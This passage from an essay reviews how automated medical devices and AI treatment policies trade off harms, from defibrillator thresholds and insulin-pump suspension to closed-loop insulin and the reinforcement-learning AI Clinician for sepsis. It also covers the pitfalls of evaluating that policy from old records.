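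*The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose doctors went further and set the devices to treat only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. About 2% of the patients received inappropriate therapy each year, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the programming. This is reassuring, but the registry has no comparison group, and a few extra deaths among 500 very ill patients would be hard to notice.

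Advice to doctors changed after MADIT-RIT. *Survival benefit of primary prevention implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator/cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator*, a Japanese registry study, reports that devices had generally begun treating at 150 to 170 beats a minute. The later recommendation was to wait 60 seconds at rates of 170 or more, or only to monitor them, and to treat promptly only above a threshold of 200 to 250. A 2015 international consensus statement recommends a lowest treatment threshold of 185 to 200 for patients who have never had a dangerous arrhythmia, and a wait of 6 to 12 seconds or 30 beats.

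Cardiologists and manufacturers set this trade-off, usually without asking patients how they would weigh a needless shock against a small risk of a late one. Stuart, in *AHA*, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff, who accepted that waiting for certainty would mean "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected it to save more lives overall. Wilkoff takes the designer's view in Thoma's moral proxy problem. That view is hard to object to here, because most patients would also prefer the setting with fewer shocks and fewer deaths.

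MADIT-RIT provides limited evidence about decision rules because high-rate programming reduced both needless shocks and deaths. High-rate programming was therefore the better choice however severe anyone considered a needless shock. The trial showed that the old threshold was too low, but it did not find the best one. Suppose that raising the threshold further would spare 40 patients in 1,000 a needless shock but cause one more death. Choosing between those settings would require a weight for the severity of a needless shock relative to a death, which MADIT-RIT does not provide.

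### Stopping insulin when glucose is low

Low glucose is an immediate danger, while high glucose does much of its harm over years. A pump also cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Today's Medical Developments (2013) quotes the diabetes specialist Richard Bergenstal, who warned that low glucose can be catastrophic at night, when a sleeping patient may not notice the symptoms.

Designers therefore have two good reasons to make a controller penalise lows more heavily than highs, as the clinicians behind the Glycemia Risk Index did. The simplest way to do this is with a rule that stops insulin when glucose falls to a threshold.

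*Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues, 2013) reports a study of this rule, ASPIRE In-Home. The study recruited people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes who had at least two night-time glucose lows during a two-week trial run. All 247 used a pump and a glucose sensor for three months. For 121, the pump also stopped delivering insulin for up to two hours when the sensor read 70 mg/dL or less. Patients could later raise this threshold to as much as 90 mg/dL.

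The main measure of benefit, which combined how far and how long glucose stayed below 65 mg/dL during night-time lows, was 37.5% smaller in the group with automatic suspension. These patients also had fewer night-time lows, 1.5 a week instead of 2.2. Their sensors read below 70 mg/dL for 6% of the night, compared with 10% in the control group, a difference of about 24 minutes over a ten-hour night. The reduction was greatest for the deepest lows, with 57% less time below 50 mg/dL.

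The researchers also limited how much high glucose they would accept in return. They measured glycated haemoglobin, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past few months, and decided beforehand that the rule would fail if they could not rule out a rise of 0.4 percentage points or more. The difference was 0.05 points, and the upper end of its confidence interval was 0.15. This limit resembles the 1% cap on deaths in the bleeding example. Setting it at 0.4 was a value judgement, but the result was so far below it that a much stricter limit would have led to the same conclusion.

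Four patients in the control group had a severe low, meaning a coma, a seizure or a need for medical help, and nobody in the suspension group did. This difference is encouraging but not conclusive, because all four would fall in the control group about one time in 15 even if suspension had no effect. The trial found no difference in quality of life.

The longest suspensions show why stopping a drug is different from reversing its effects. Bergenstal and colleagues analysed 1,438 night-time suspensions that lasted the full two hours.

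| Sensor glucose | Below 70 mg/dL | 70–200 mg/dL | Above 200 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| When insulin restarted | 33.1% | 64.8% | 2.2% |
| Two hours later | 3.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% |

After two hours without new insulin, a third of the readings were still low because earlier doses were still working. Two hours after delivery restarted, a quarter were high. These high readings fit the transition harm described earlier, although some patients may have eaten during those four hours, which the researchers could not check. The two-hour cap limits the harm from a false reading, since a pump with a faulty sensor could otherwise withhold insulin all night. A longer cap might reduce the remaining lows, but it would probably also increase the rebound in glucose.

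The trial has other limits. Medtronic, which makes the pump, funded the study, and its employees helped collect and analyse the data. Patients knew which group they were in. The sensor that triggered the suspensions also measured the lows, with a typical error of 13.6%, so only the glycated haemoglobin test provided an independent check on glucose. The patients were unusually prone to lows at night, so the benefit would probably be smaller for most people with diabetes.

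Medtronic chose the range of thresholds and the two-hour cap. Patients had some control over the threshold, but 97% of suspensions happened at the initial setting of 70, so the designer's choice about risk usually stood.

### Letting the pump choose every dose

Suspension allows only the programmed dose or none. Closed-loop systems select from a range of doses every few minutes, increasing delivery when glucose is rising and reducing it when glucose is falling.

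In 2019, Brown and colleagues reported a six-month trial of one such system, Control-IQ, in 168 people with type 1 diabetes. Patients on the system spent 71% of the time in the target glucose range, up from 61%, while the control group, who used a sensor and an ordinary pump, stayed at 59%. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, by 0.9 percentage points more than in the control group. As with the defibrillators, the system reduced both harms, in this case high and low glucose.

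A 2025 trial by Kudva and colleagues extended this to 319 adults with type 2 diabetes who used insulin. Over 13 weeks, average glycated haemoglobin fell from 8.2% to 7.3% with a later version of the system and from 8.1% to 7.7% with the patients' usual insulin treatment plus a sensor. Almost all of the improvement came from reducing high glucose, because lows were already rare in both groups. The only severe low occurred in a patient using the automated system. One event is weak evidence about the risk, but it illustrates why a controller that increases doses by itself should not be judged on average glucose alone.

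Control-IQ's manufacturer sets its main glucose targets, and users can switch to different ones for sleep and exercise. In both trials, patients using a self-acting device had better glucose control than the comparison group. But neither trial was long enough to measure blindness, kidney failure or other long-term harms, so the claim that patients will be healthier in 20 years depends on older evidence about the effects of high glucose.

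### The AI Clinician

Sepsis can make blood pressure fall so low that organs fail. Doctors raise the pressure with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Too little treatment can deprive the organs of blood, but too much fluid can build up in the tissues and damage them. Nobody knows the best balance for each patient.

In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that used reinforcement learning to derive a treatment policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions. Every four hours, it assigned the patient to one of 750 groups with similar measurements and recommended one of five dose levels of fluid and one of five of vasopressor. In training, it received 100 points if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and lost 100 if not, with no points for intermediate results.

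The reward was therefore the same for every survivor, whether they went home well or left hospital with failed kidneys. Hours of low blood pressure mattered only if they changed the chance of dying.

*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) gives a good reason for scoring a system on survival. Treatments that improve short-term measures such as blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can make long-term survival worse, so a system rewarded for better readings might harm patients while its score went up. However, a system scored on survival learns only whether each patient lived after a long series of decisions, not which decision was responsible.

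The researchers then estimated how patients in 128 other hospitals would have fared under the AI's policy. The policy scored 84.5 and the doctors' treatment scored 56.9. Since each survivor adds 100 points and each death subtracts 100, a score of 84.5 implies that at most 8% of patients would die, compared with the 16.4% who actually died in hospital. Halving deaths from sepsis just by changing the doses of two existing treatments would be astonishing, so the researchers' method of estimation needs close scrutiny.

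### Judging a policy from old records

Nobody had treated those patients as the AI recommended, so the researchers had to find patients whose doctors happened to do the same thing. The method, called importance sampling, gives each patient a weight:

weight = (π₁ ÷ b₁) × (π₂ ÷ b₂) × …

Here π is the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received at each step, and b is the probability that doctors would. If the new policy always picks a single option, π is zero whenever the doctor did something else, and that patient drops out of the estimate. If doctors agreed with the policy half the time, only one patient in 8,192 would match it over all 13 steps.

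*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) used a design very similar to the AI Clinician's, with the same source of records, 750 groups of patient states and 25 treatment options. It appeared a few months before the AI Clinician and shared three authors with it. Of its 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 contributed to the estimate for the learned policy. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, with about 15 hours of recorded treatment instead of 52.

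One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above every other policy tested. The only patients whose care matched that policy had needed neither treatment, and they tended to survive because they were less ill.

The AI Clinician's designers reduced the problem by giving the 24 options the system did not recommend a combined probability of 1%, so that no patient dropped out entirely. But if that 1% is spread evenly, each disagreement between clinician and system still makes a patient count less than 1/2,000 as much as an agreement would, other things being equal.

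A second piece of evidence for the AI Clinician was that patients whose doses were closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, but also for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Doctors give large doses to the sickest patients, who are most likely to die, so almost any policy that usually recommends small doses will show this pattern. *Precision medicine in sepsis*, a recent review, also says that the association does not show that following the AI Clinician improves outcomes.

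Gottesman and colleagues also observed that learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. These patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, and the records contained almost no examples of what happened without it. The software therefore tended to favour minimal treatment, which was almost untried, over aggressive treatment, which had a bad record. A clinician would recognise this as dangerous, but a score based only on survival in the records did not flag the danger.

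The AI Clinician had some protection against this, because its designers excluded changes in a patient's condition that they had seen fewer than five times after a given treatment. Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 groups, doctors had chosen the recommended option more than 5% of the time. In the other 237, almost a third, doctors had chosen it at most 5% of the time.

In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician on several of these grounds, including the high score of a policy that gave no drugs. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the system recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it was clearly not just favouring no treatment. That answers the charge of favouring no treatment, but a policy that recommends plenty of drugs can still get a misleadingly high score if the score is based on a few unrepresentative patients. Komorowski and colleagues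 also pointed out that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and far fewer patients, and said that their own system was "nowhere near ready" to treat patients by itself.

Newer work has added to the doubts. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to study the common practice of dividing records into fixed time steps, such as the AI Clinician's four-hour steps. Policies trained this way adapted poorly when decisions came at irregular times, and the usual checks on old records did not reveal the weakness. Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, report difficulties applying the AI Clinician to emergency departments, where much of the early sepsis treatment takes place.

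### What researchers have tested since

Later studies have shown doctors sepsis recommendations from AI systems, but have not yet let the systems control treatment. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment in a simulated intensive-care room, where clinicians received both safe and unsafe recommendations. There is no agreed right answer in sepsis treatment, so the researchers had to ask a panel of specialists which recommendations were unsafe.

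The most informative test, which used a different model, is *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 228 American critical-care physicians chose treatments for patients in six difficult written cases. Five experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician saw one type of AI advice and also made one decision without any.

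| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Estimated share if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest, apparently because physicians adjusted poor recommendations instead of accepting or ignoring them. Some said the advice made them think harder about the patient.

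The most relevant figure for a machine that acts alone is the estimate that, with nobody to correct it, the model would have chosen a top-rated treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians working by themselves did so 47.1% of the time. The researchers deliberately picked hard cases, and expert ratings are only a substitute for real patient outcomes. Even so, on these cases the model acting alone would have done worse than an ordinary physician.

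Another successor is OVISS, a 2025 study that Sivaraman and colleagues cite, which used reinforcement learning to decide when to start one drug, vasopressin. This leaves two options at each step instead of 25, which makes matching patients easier to find, but the evaluation again relied on past records.

In sepsis, researchers set the trade-off by rewarding survival alone, and there is no evidence yet on whether patients fare better. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends keeping a clinician in charge, partly because these methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, which is rarely true. For example, a doctor may give more fluid because a patient looks grey and clammy, but the database may not record that.

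### From a few options to many

The defibrillator and suspension trials are easy to interpret because each changed a single feature of a simple rule. A surgical robot or sepsis controller makes many kinds of decision, and no trial could test every combination. For example, 25 options at each of 13 steps produce more possible courses of treatment than there have ever been patients.

Researchers can test these rules fairly by randomly assigning patients to one complete rule or another, as the closed-loop insulin trials did, without testing each dose separately. Such a trial could compare a robot that minimises expected harm with one that minimises the worst possible harm.

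Feedback matters more than the number of options. The effect of a closed-loop pump's doses shows up in its glucose readings within hours, so the pump can correct a mistake before it does much damage. Gottesman and colleagues contrast diabetes, where software can be rewarded at every step for keeping glucose in range, with sepsis, where the reward depends on whether the patient survives. The success of closed-loop insulin is therefore good evidence for other systems with a quick and reliable measurement, perhaps including those that control blood pressure during surgery. It is much weaker evidence for a robot that cuts vessels, because a wrong cut cannot be corrected at the next reading.

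An average result can also hide failures in the cases where options differ most. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model in Sivaraman and colleagues' study scored 2.97 points better than doctors overall, but 1.43 points worse where the plausible treatments were very different. That shortfall could be due to chance, but the drop in performance compared with other cases was statistically significant. Severe illness alone did not cause a similar drop, which suggests that the choice of treatment was the difficulty, not how sick the patient was. Clamping, cauterising and withdrawing are very different treatments, so a trial of a surgical robot should report such cases separately.

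The options a device has can change the rule it learns in ways that a two-option trial would not reveal. When Gottesman and colleagues let their software decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, it chose the tube noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and the tube was the only care it could give. The overuse disappeared once it could also give fluids and vasopressors. A robot that could only clamp might likewise clamp too often, and a trial of that robot would be weak evidence about one that could also call a surgeon.

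Finally, none of the device trials required a judgment about how bad one harm is compared with another, because the better setting reduced one harm without measurably increasing the other. In the case of the bleeding vessel, any option that reduces one harm increases the other. A trial of WITHDRAW against CLAMP would measure how often the surgeon comes too late, which is now a guess, but patients would still have to say how much tissue they would give up to avoid that chance of death.
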